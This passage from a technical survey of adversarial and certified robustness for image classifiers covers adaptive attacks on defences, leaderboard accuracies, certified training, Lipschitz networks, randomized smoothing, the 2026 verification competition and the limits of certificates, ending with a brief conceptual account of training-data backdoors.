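- Some altered the image or the network at random. The attack averaged the gradient over many random draws.
- Some passed the image through such a long calculation that the gradient vanished or became enormous. The attack rewrote the problem in terms of different variables.

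These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Adversarial training did not depend on gradient masking, and the version Athalye and colleagues tested kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 0.031. They also listed warning signs of masking, such as an attack without access to gradients succeeding more often than one with access.

This problem persists in recent defences. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, describes a defence that makes an abrupt choice inside the classifier and warns that a simple evaluation would overstate its robustness. Wang therefore used an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence, that worked through several substitute models. The problem can also affect adversarial training. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a finding that TRADES, a popular variant, masks gradients under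 some settings.

### Empirical robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 of its entries with ordinary networks. The most robust entry for each ℓ∞ test had these results:

| Images | ℓ∞ limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
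| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All three use a method from *MeanSparse* (2024) that suppresses small variations in a network's internal values after adversarial training. The method raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 59.56% to 62.12%.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Depending on the test, the robust networks' accuracy on these images averaged 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

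The newest entry dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may lag behind the best current methods, and Wang reports improving several leading models. Researchers still use it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) took 17 of its robust ImageNet classifiers from the leaderboard. A stronger attack could lower all of these figures.

### Certified training

Certified training replaces the attack used in adversarial training with bound propagation, so it minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For each training image, it calculates a lower bound on every margin, then computes the loss as if each margin were equal to its bound.

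The earlier network with two identical neurons, ReLU(x + 1), had a true margin of 0.1, but interval bounds could only show that the margin was at least −0.9. With two labels, the loss at a margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), so the true worst-case loss is 0.64 and the interval bound gives 1.24. Training can reduce the 1.24 by shrinking the contributions of the two neurons, which cancel in the network but not in interval arithmetic. Interval bounds are then more accurate for the trained network, but the network has less freedom to fit the data.

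Training with tighter bounds has in practice given worse results than training with interval bounds, though one might expect the opposite. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites evidence that tighter bounds make the objective harder to optimise.

If the interval-bound loss for an image is below 0.69, every margin is positive and the image is certified. But training controls the average loss, and an average of 0.3 still allows up to 43% of the training images to have a loss above 0.69. The average doesn't include images that arrive later, so each of those needs its own verification.

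Most recent methods mix the result of an attack with the interval bound, because training on interval bounds alone reduces accuracy too much. The mixed loss is not a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. Suppose an attack finds a margin of 0.5 for some image, while the true minimum is −0.1 and the interval bound is −0.9. Weighting the attack's result by 0.9 and the interval bound by 0.1 gives a margin of 0.36, so the training loss looks acceptable although an adversarial example exists. Only a verifier run after training can rule out such cases.

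### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods published in 2026 use knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher, here an accurate, adversarially trained network. De Palma trained the student to match the teacher's internal values, while Melis and colleagues trained it to give attacked images the same label probabilities that the teacher gives the originals. Both kept interval bounds in the training objective so that a verifier could still check the student. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255.

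| Training | Unaltered images | After AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds alone, as cited by Melis and colleagues | 67.49% | not given | 55.99% |
| Mixed loss without a teacher, De Palma | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
| Mixed loss with a teacher, De Palma | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| Teacher's probabilities and interval bounds, Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
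| Adversarial training alone, the teacher used by Melis and colleagues | 88.67% | 72.41% | none of the first 10 images |

The gains from distillation are small. In De Palma's experiments, it raised certified accuracy by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, but made no clear difference on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Melis and colleagues report a lead of 5.40 points over De Palma's method, but they compared their network with their own rerun of that method. Against the published result they cite, the lead is 0.48 points, and their network labels fewer unaltered images correctly.

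### A penalty that does give a bound

Athalye and colleagues left two defences out of their case study because these came with proofs. One of them, by Sinha and colleagues (2018), trains against an attacker who may move an input any distance but pays for the squared distance. For each training input x, the penalised worst-case loss is

φ(x) = max over all x′ of [ℓ(x′) − γ‖x′ − x‖₂²],

where γ is the price of distance and ℓ(x′) is the loss at x′ with the label of x. Training minimises the average of φ.

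This gives a bound on the average loss after the inputs change. Suppose that each input x moves to some x′ and that the average squared distance is at most ρ. Because φ(x) is a maximum over every possible x′, it is at least as large as the expression in brackets for the x′ that actually occurs. Rearranging gives

ℓ(x′) ≤ φ(x) + γ‖x′ − x‖₂².

Averaging both sides over all the inputs then gives

average loss after the change ≤ average of φ + γρ.

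The bound covers every distribution of inputs that someone could produce from the original at an average cost of at most ρ. The lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another is a form of Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart they are. If γ = 5, ρ = 0.01 and the average of φ is 0.15, the average loss cannot exceed 0.20. Each misclassified input has a loss of at least 0.69, so at most 29% of the changed inputs can be misclassified.

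The proof requires the true maximum, which an ordinary attack may miss. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most M per unit of distance, any γ above M/2 makes the expression in brackets curve downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak that a simple gradient search can approach as closely as needed. This condition rules out ordinary ReLU networks, whose slopes change abruptly, and a valid M is hard to calculate for a large smooth network. The proof must also allow for statistical error, because the training data are only a sample of the inputs the system will receive.

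The bound applies to an average, so it does not certify any single input. A ρ of 0.01 allows every input to move by 0.1, but it also allows one input in a hundred to move by 1 if the rest stay fixed. The bound also does not cover large changes that affect every image. Darkening a CIFAR-10 image by lowering each of its 3,072 values by 0.1 gives a squared distance of about 31, roughly 3,000 times this ρ.

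## How much can current methods certify?

With certified training, a network can be proved to classify about 65% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under any perturbation up to an ℓ∞ distance of 2/255. For other images, norms and distances, the certified share ranges from about 80% to almost zero. A certified accuracy therefore means little without the data, the norm, the distance and the network's accuracy on unaltered images.

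### Lipschitz networks with two billion weights

Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million weights. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion.

The first concerns how training keeps each weight matrix W orthogonal. At each step, LipNeXt's training program multiplies W by exp(Δ), where Δ is a small matrix with Δᵀ = −Δ, instead of recomputing W from an unrestricted matrix. Because Δ is small, a short sum such as I + Δ + ½Δ² is close enough to the exponential. After each pass through the training data, the program replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix to remove the accumulated error.

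The other change concerns convolution, which most image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels by replacing each value in a grid with a weighted sum of the values around it. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single grid, wrapped round at the edges, preserves every distance only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the grid and flip the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its internal values by one position and mixes them with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, one network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

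| Images | Weights | ℓ2 radius | Unaltered images | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 256 million | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

The two ImageNet results come from separately trained networks. Both CIFAR-10 results come from a single network that was also trained on artificial images. A network with 256 million weights, trained only on the original CIFAR-10 training images, had a certified accuracy of 73.2% at radius 36/255 and 43.3% at radius 108/255.

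An ℓ2 radius of 1 allows very little change if an attacker spreads it evenly over an ImageNet picture. A picture of the usual size has 150,528 numbers, so each could move by 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026, which is two-thirds of one brightness step. Within the same radius, the attacker could instead change a single number from 0 to 1.

At radius 1, LipNeXt certifies about 8 percentage points more of ImageNet than the earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison, which had only 51 million weights. At radius 36/255, its lead is 3.6 points over the best network trained on the same data, but only 0.5 points over a network with 86 million weights also trained on artificial images.

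Certified accuracy continues to improve with network size, but slowly. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion weights added 1.3 points at radius 1. If each further doubling added the same amount, certifying half of ImageNet at that radius would take about 21 more doublings, or two million times as many weights. This is a crude extrapolation from two networks, but it suggests that size alone will not be enough to reach that level.

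### Randomized smoothing certifies more at a higher cost

Smoothing had already certified a much larger share of ImageNet at the same radius. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified 54.3% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1 by placing a noise-removing model in front of an ordinary classifier. The two models had about 860 million weights in total, and the smoothed classifier labelled 77.1% of unaltered images correctly. The classifier was trained on a much larger image collection than LipNeXt was, so the certification method accounts for only part of the difference.

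Hu and colleagues object that up to 0.1% of smoothing certificates may be wrong, which they consider too many for security-critical uses. They also say that reducing this rate requires many more noisy copies of the input. This second claim is too strong, because a far lower failure probability shrinks the certified radius only slightly for the same number of copies.

The objection that smoothing takes too much computation is stronger, since the computation required has led most researchers to test it on at most 1,000 images. With 1,000 images, sampling error alone makes a result near 54% uncertain by about three percentage points either way.

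*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the computation this takes by calculating how noise spreads through a linear approximation of the network. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. The paper also lists earlier results that show how much smoothing depends on how the base classifier was trained. At an ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes) of 0.5, smoothing with uniform noise certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images if the classifier had trained on noisy images, but only 10.2%, about the same as guessing among ten classes, if it had not.

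Speed matters even more in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel in an image, for example as road or pedestrian. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built Lipschitz networks for street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They computed a certificate in less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than smoothing for comparable certificates.

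A Lipschitz-based certificate for image segmentation can limit how many pixels change label at once. The Lipschitz constant bounds the combined movement of all the pixels' scores, so an attacker has to divide that movement among the pixels. For an attack of ℓ2 size ε, the squared certified radii of the changed pixels can add up to at most ε². If every pixel had a radius of 0.01, an attack of size 0.1 could change at most 100 labels in an image of about a million pixels. When the radii differ, the limit is found by sorting the pixels by radius and counting up from the smallest until the sum of squares would exceed ε². The true maximum may be lower, because the calculation may allow score changes that no real input can produce.

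### The 2026 verification competition

Verifiers based on bound propagation compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Many of the properties are local robustness, but others include the safety of a controller.

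A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing if it runs out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer. If tools give conflicting results, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that demonstrates it, under rules that allow for rounding. The organisers ran every tool on rented computers of equal cost.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the linear bounds and case splitting of CROWN and Beta-CROWN with other methods. The table shows its results on six sets of problems and on the entire main track.

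| Networks | Weights per network | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, for aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Networks from certified training | not given | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
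| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole main track | | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

The second-place tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. Its developers made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries an attack and then bound propagation without splitting, solved 1,551, so simple methods can solve nearly half of the problems.

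Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each and were used by Katz and colleagues to test their verifier. Each of the 45 networks uses five inputs about the positions and movements of two aircraft to advise whether to turn. The first attempts to verify their properties took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The 47 problems that ended in refutations are useful too, since each refutation gives a situation in which a network violates a property that its designers wanted.

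VGG-16 has about 10,000 times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties tested on it, and three other tools proved 15 or 16. The time limit averaged 20 minutes per property, and the permitted changes ranged from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The 18 properties are too few and too varied to estimate certified accuracy on ImageNet, but they show that the number of weights alone does not determine how hard a proof is. The competition's vision transformers were harder to verify, although they had only about 70,000 weights.

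The shares solved are also not certified accuracies. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmark sets, for example, exclude images that a simple verifier could already certify.

### Images on which the verifier runs out of time

Ladner and colleagues also report results on 10,000 test images for each network produced by certified training, with α,β-CROWN allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and ℓ∞ distance | Network | Unaltered images | Certified | Out of time |
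|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wider | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The 66.04% is about one point above the best distillation result, which used a different verification run. The wider network for the same distance seems worse, but the undecided images could reverse the order. If all of them were robust, the standard network would reach 72.62% and the wider one 74.61%, so these results don't show which network is more robust. Faster computers or better verifiers could settle the question, so this is an engineering limit.

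### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Training for a larger radius usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. When Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt for an ℓ2 radius of 1 instead of 36/255, its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images fell from 57.0% to 41.0%. The most robust ImageNet network on the RobustBench leaderboard has no certificates but labels 78.80% of unaltered images correctly.

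The best choice of network can also change with the radius. AOL, an older Lipschitz network, correctly labels 71.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 85.0% for the LipNeXt network with 256 million weights trained without artificial images. AOL certifies fewer images than LipNeXt at a radius of 36/255 (64.0% compared with 73.2%), but more at 108/255 (49.0% compared with 43.3%).

A developer has to decide what size of attack matters before choosing a network. If attacks are unlikely, lower accuracy on ordinary inputs may cause more errors than certified robustness prevents.

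### How much the random seed matters

Most published figures describe a single training run. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and changed only the random seed. All ten were about 99.4% accurate or slightly better, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 images per network at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.007, with a limit of five minutes per image. The average share of images certified was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst.

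The choice of distance explains part of this spread. The average share fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. When the share falls this steeply, small differences in how far each network's robustness extends produce large differences in the certified share. On a second task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points.

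Choosing the best seed after verification may not help with new images. Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and compared the share of images certified for each network in the two halves. For the digits, the correlation between halves was at least 0.97, so a network that did well on one half also did well on the other. For the Mars pictures, it fell as low as 0.31.

The seed study also compared the spread with the gains claimed in 11 papers, none of which gave a confidence interval. The gains included LipNeXt's 8 points on ImageNet, and the largest was 9.85 points. But the study's ten networks had ordinary training, with nothing in the objective to make them easier to certify, whereas in many of the 11 papers the networks were trained for certification. De Palma's six certified-training runs agreed to within a fraction of a point. The seed study is a good reason to repeat training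 runs, but it does not show that the published gains were due to chance.

### A proved limit on relaxing neurons separately

Better training and more computing power could improve all the figures above. Some limits, however, are theorems that hold for every method that meets their assumptions. One, the convex relaxation barrier, applies to verifiers that approximate each neuron separately and do not split the problem into cases.

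Some verifiers replace the graph of each unstable ReLU with a convex region that contains it. A region is convex if it includes the line segment between any two of its points. Every convex region that contains the graph also contains the triangle formed by the graph and the line segment joining its ends, so these verifiers cannot prove a better lower bound on the margin than the triangles allow, however long they run.

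In the earlier example with two identical neurons, h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x), the triangles allow h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.25 when x = 0. The lower limit was therefore −0.15, although the true margin is 0.1. No other way of relaxing the neurons separately could improve on that limit.

The theorem does not rule out splitting into cases or considering the two neurons together. A region for the pair can include the constraint h₁ = h₂, which gives the correct margin. α,β-CROWN uses both splitting and constraints that connect several neurons, which takes more computation. Training can also produce networks for which the triangles lose little precision.

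### Why smoothing gives small ℓ∞ radii

Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives a certified ℓ2 radius R. If an attacker changes each of n input values by ε, the ℓ2 distance is ε√n. The certified ℓ∞ radius is therefore R/√n.

The vote share alone cannot justify an ℓ∞ radius larger than R/√n, where R is the certified ℓ2 radius and n is the number of input values. In the worst case for the ℓ2 radius, the decision boundary is flat, and it may be perpendicular to the direction in which every input value rises equally. An attack that raises every value by ε then moves the input a distance of ε√n straight towards the boundary, and reaches it when ε√n = R.

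With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 unanimous votes, R is about 1.9. This gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.034 (almost 9/255) for a CIFAR-10 image, but only 0.005 (slightly more than 1/255) for an ImageNet image. Reaching the usual ImageNet test distance of 4/255 with the same votes would require a σ of about 1.6. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so noise of that size would hide most of the image.

Other kinds of noise have the same problem. In 2020, Blum, Dick and colleagues proved that noise can guarantee an ℓ∞ radius ε for every possible base classifier only if its typical size in almost every pixel grows at least in proportion to ε√n.

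Both results assume that the certificate uses only the votes and must hold for any base classifier. A method that also uses facts about the particular classifier could do better. Shrinking the image before adding noise can also help. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels cannot increase an ℓ∞ change, and it divides n by 16, so the same vote share gives four times the ℓ∞ radius. But the classifier then has less detail. Neither result limits how many images smoothing can certify in the ℓ2 norm.

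### When classes lie close together

The data can also make accuracy and robustness conflict, whatever the classifier. Suppose the inputs are single numbers spread evenly between 0 and 2, labelled A below 1 and B from 1 upwards. A classifier that changes its answer at 1 is always correct. But if an attacker can move each input by up to 0.1, they can push inputs between 0.9 and 1.1 across that boundary, so robust accuracy is 90%.

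No other classifier can be both correct and robust on more than 90% of inputs. We can pair each input x between 0.8 and 1 with x + 0.2, which has the other label. The point halfway between them is within 0.1 of both, so a classifier that was correct and robust on both inputs would have to give that point both labels. Every classifier therefore fails on at least one input in each pair, which amounts to at least 10% of all inputs.

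Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, derive an upper limit of this kind on certified accuracy for real data. They base it on the Bayes error, which is the share of inputs that even the best possible classifier would get wrong because the same input can belong to more than one class. They show that this error changes when inputs can be perturbed. For CIFAR-10 the limit is 67.49%. The best method they cite reaches 62.84% at an ℓ∞ distance of 2/255, and the newer result of 66.04% is less than 1.5 points below the limit.

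The argument assumes a fixed distribution of inputs and requires the label to stay the same under every permitted change. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) studies a weaker requirement, that the label stay the same under most permitted changes. Even the best possible classifier makes some errors under this requirement, but the proved minimum error corresponds to the Bayes error for a much smaller distance.

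The 67.49% figure also depends on an estimate of how much the classes overlap, since nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. This estimate is probably too pessimistic. People can't see a change of 2/255, so they should label the altered images about as accurately as the originals. And a network on the RobustBench leaderboard keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack at 8/255, four times as large a change. For the 67.49% limit to be right, that network would have to fail on many images for which the attacks found no adversarial example.

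## Which inputs does a certificate leave uncovered?

Each certificate covers only small alterations to one input, measured in one norm. It doesn't cover fog, a tilted camera or a sticker on a road sign. Better verifiers and larger networks can raise certified accuracy, but they don't remove this limit. A certificate also gives no protection if the original label was wrong.

### Wrong answers and attacked inputs

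Cullen and colleagues point out that the certified radius is a safe distance from the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Researchers often describe it as a safe distance from the nearest adversarial example, but this is equivalent only if the classifier labelled the original input correctly. Researchers can check whether the label is correct on a test set but not in deployment.

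If a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 gave one label 75% of the votes, and gave that same label for every possible input, its certified radius would be 0.34 everywhere. On CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of test images in its ten classes, it would have a certificate for every image and mislabel 90% of them.

An attacked input can have a certificate. Suppose inputs are single numbers and the right label is A for everything below 1.5, but a classifier switches from A to B at 1. An attacker moves the input 0.9 to 1.2, which changes the classifier's label from A to B. Although the attack succeeded, the input 1.2 has a valid certificate with a radius of 0.2, the distance back to the switch.

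A system can rule out such an attack by requiring a larger radius. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) proves this for an attacker who can move an input by at most ε. If the input that arrives has a certified radius of at least ε, the original input lies within that radius, so the attack did not change the label. In the example, a system that required a radius of 0.3 would reject 1.2. Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning when the attacker's norm and limit are known.

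The rule still doesn't guarantee a correct label. The unaltered input 1.4 has a radius of 0.4 and passes the check, but its label is B and should be A. As Brau and colleagues note, certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer at prediction time.

### When the attacker uses another norm

An attacker doesn't have to keep changes small in the norm that the developer chose. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about two-thirds of one brightness step. The smallest change that an ordinary image file can store is one whole step, and the certificate covers a change of that size to at most 65,025 of the picture's 150,528 brightness values, or 43%.

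Cullen and colleagues give a general rule for the ℓp norms, the family that includes ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. If a certificate for an input of n numbers has radius r in the ℓp norm, the radius it guarantees in the ℓq norm is

r if q is smaller than p, and r × n^(1/q − 1/p) if q is larger.

Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to ℓ2 therefore does not increase its radius. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ certificate of 2/255 covers some changes with an ℓ2 size of 0.43, namely those that move every number by the full 2/255. But its guaranteed ℓ2 radius is only 2/255, or about 0.008, because an attacker allowed a larger ℓ2 change could apply all of it to one number and exceed the ℓ∞ limit.

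### Patches and rotations

Physical attacks usually make a large change to a small part of the picture. Mangal and colleagues list patches that make a vehicle's software misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and eyeglasses that defeat face recognition. A 10-by-10-pixel sticker covers 0.2% of a 224-by-224 picture. If it changes each of the 300 color values in those pixels by 0.5, the change has an ℓ2 norm of about 8.7, far outside a certified radius of 1.

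A slight rotation can also change a pixel by many times more than 2/255, for example by replacing a white pixel with a dark one where a runway marking meets tarmac. Testing a grid of angles does not prove robustness because, as *TSS* (2020) notes, the possible angles form a continuous range. The classifier could fail between two tested angles.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, solve this by treating the angle itself as the input. The team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wants to verify networks that detect runways. As the angle changes, the brightness of each pixel in the rotated picture follows a curve. Their program, Super-DeepG, finds a straight line below each curve in three steps:

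1. Calculate the pixel's brightness at a few angles and draw a line on or below all these values.
2. Calculate a limit on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change with the angle.
3. Measure the gap at many evenly spaced angles, and lower the line enough to allow for any dip between them.

For example, if the gap can change by at most 0.05 per degree and every angle is within 0.05° of a measured one, the curve can dip by at most another 0.0025. The same procedure gives an upper line. CROWN then propagates both lines through the network to bound the margins. Splitting the range of angles into short intervals keeps the lines close to the curves.

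The certified column in the table gives the share of images that the network provably labels correctly at every angle in the range.

| Images | Rotation either way | Unaltered images | Certified | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30° | 98% | 98% | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10° | 74% | 65% | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, network trained for geometric certificates | 10° | 80.47% | 63.1% | 10,000 |
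| TinyImageNet | 5° | not given | 18% | 100 |
| TinyImageNet, network trained for geometric certificates | 5° | 26.01% | 13.0% | 10,000 |

The CIFAR-10 proofs in the second row took about two seconds per image. The older method that Super-DeepG builds on took 40 minutes per image, but it ran without a graphics processor. The results from 100 images are rough, since sampling error alone could move the 65% by about nine points either way.

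These certificates assume that software rotates a finished picture and fills in each pixel by a standard formula, bilinear interpolation, whereas a camera that tilts also records new scenery at the corners. A certificate for rotation alone does not cover a picture that is both rotated and darker. The method handles only classifiers so far, and the team names object detection as the next step towards applying it to runways.

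Randomized smoothing can also certify a classifier against image transformations. *TSS* transforms copies of the image by random amounts and takes the most common prediction. The proof is simplest for Gaussian blur, because two blurs in a row equal one stronger blur, so an attacker's blur only changes the total amount. Each rotation interpolates the pixels again, so two rotations in a row don't exactly equal one, and the proof has to allow for the difference. *GSmooth* (2022) extends the method to transformations with no simple formula, such as zoom blur and pixelation.

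### Fog and other learned changes

No single parameter describes fog the way an angle describes a rotation. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) used a generative model, a network that produces pictures. Their model takes a photograph and a short list of numbers, called a code, and redraws the scene with more or less fog. They joined this model and the classifier into one network whose input is the code, then used a verifier to try to prove that the label stays the same for every code up to a size δ.

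The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images the verifier certified, with a limit of 20 minutes per image.

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Handwritten digits, shear (a sideways slant) | 76 | 4 | 0 |

Some of the images without a certificate may still be robust. The classifiers were also much smaller than those in common use.

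Training on the expected change helped substantially. Under the learned shear, an ordinary digit classifier's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 71.6%, while a network trained with that shear kept an accuracy of 96.5%. The experiment also showed that proofs can reveal differences between networks that test accuracy does not. Two other networks had nearly the same accuracy on sheared digits, 78.7% and 79.5%, but at δ = 0.1 the verifier certified 37.0% of the images it tried for one and 73.8% for the other.

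The guarantee is only as good as the generative model. The δ in the guarantee has no physical unit, so nobody can translate δ = 0.2 into metres of visibility. The best theoretical support for the approach, restated in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), is that if the generative model's average training loss is low enough, then with high probability each real changed picture lies within a small distance of one that the model can generate from a small code. But the certificate covers only the pictures that the model generates, so a real foggy photograph that differs slightly from all of them needs a further proof for that difference.

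Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions may fail in practice, and they want people to inspect what the model generates. A failed proof can help with this inspection because it may come with an image that the classifier gets wrong. If the image looks like real fog, the classifier needs work; otherwise the generative model does. Verifiers still compete on this kind of problem, and the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe included a set of distribution-shift problems from 2023.

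### Changes that alter the right answer

A change within the certified radius can also be dangerous if it alters what the picture shows. The classifier should then change its label, but the certificate guarantees that the label stays the same.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) demonstrated this on a handwritten-digit classifier with 87% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4. For each digit, a program found the most similar training image of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it within that distance. One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. At least 70% of them agreed on a different digit from the original for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

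The classifier kept the original label for 96% of the automatic examples, as its certificates would suggest. But it matched the people's labels on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade examples. The proof was correct, but it defined accuracy by the original labels, which no longer fitted the pictures.

A classifier can easily ignore visible changes to images of digits because their pixels are nearly all black or white. A classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white would ignore any change below 0.5, but a person can see a new stroke drawn in grey at 0.4. Training for robustness made the problem worse. On images that people had relabelled after changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network's labels matched theirs 33% of the time, while the labels from a network adversarially trained at that distance matched 0% of the time.

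For photographs, the usual limits are smaller relative to the changes people notice. Tramèr and colleagues needed an ℓ2 change of 19 to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet picture. For CIFAR-10, they cite changes of 25/255 that reliably misled people, about three times the larger of the usual test distances. Small objects are the exception. Suppose an obstacle on a distant runway fills 3 by 3 pixels and differs from the tarmac by 0.15 in each colour. Adding it to a picture of the empty runway changes the picture by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.78. If a network labels the empty runway "clear" with a certified radius of 1, the certificate proves that the label stays "clear" when the obstacle appears.

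Choosing a better distance does not easily solve this problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an ideal distance, one that places every picture closer to all pictures with the same correct label than to any picture with a different one, is as hard as the classification task itself. Anyone who had such a distance could label a new picture correctly by finding the nearest of a few labelled examples, one per class.

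### From the test set to new data

Certified accuracy estimates how accurate a network would be on new inputs under attack. Mangal and colleagues prove that this accuracy cannot fall below the true share of inputs that are certified and correctly classified, under three conditions: the attacker stays within the distance ε, inputs with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart, and no permitted change alters an input's correct label. The bound holds because the classifier gives each certified, correctly classified input the same label after an attack, and that label is still correct.

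A test set gives only an estimate of the true certified share. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the error. For n independent test images, the true share is at least the measured share minus

√(ln 20/(2n)),

with 95% confidence. This subtracts 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 images but 12.2 points for 100. The 65% for rotated CIFAR-10 images would then support a claim of only about 53%.

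Even this limit assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the test images. Suppose a verifier certifies 70% of a runway network's daylight images and 20% of its dusk images. If 90% of the test images are daylight, certified accuracy is 65%. If half of the landings later take place at dusk, certified accuracy on the new images falls to 45%. The test images' certificates are still valid, but the 65% average no longer applies to the images the system receives.

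Cullen and colleagues point out that the standard image collections reflect the places and cultures in which people gathered the pictures, and that the ranking of certification methods can change with the data. So the method with the best CIFAR-10 result may not be the best choice for a hospital or an airline.

### Threats that do not alter the input

Cullen and colleagues also point to attacks that don't rely on small changes to an input. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data, for example by adding pictures with a small yellow square and a label the attacker chose. The trained network returns that label whenever it sees the square. Its certificates for ordinary pictures can still be valid, because adding the square changes a picture by more than they cover. A certificate for a picture with the square would prove only that small changes to the picture won't change the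 wrong label.

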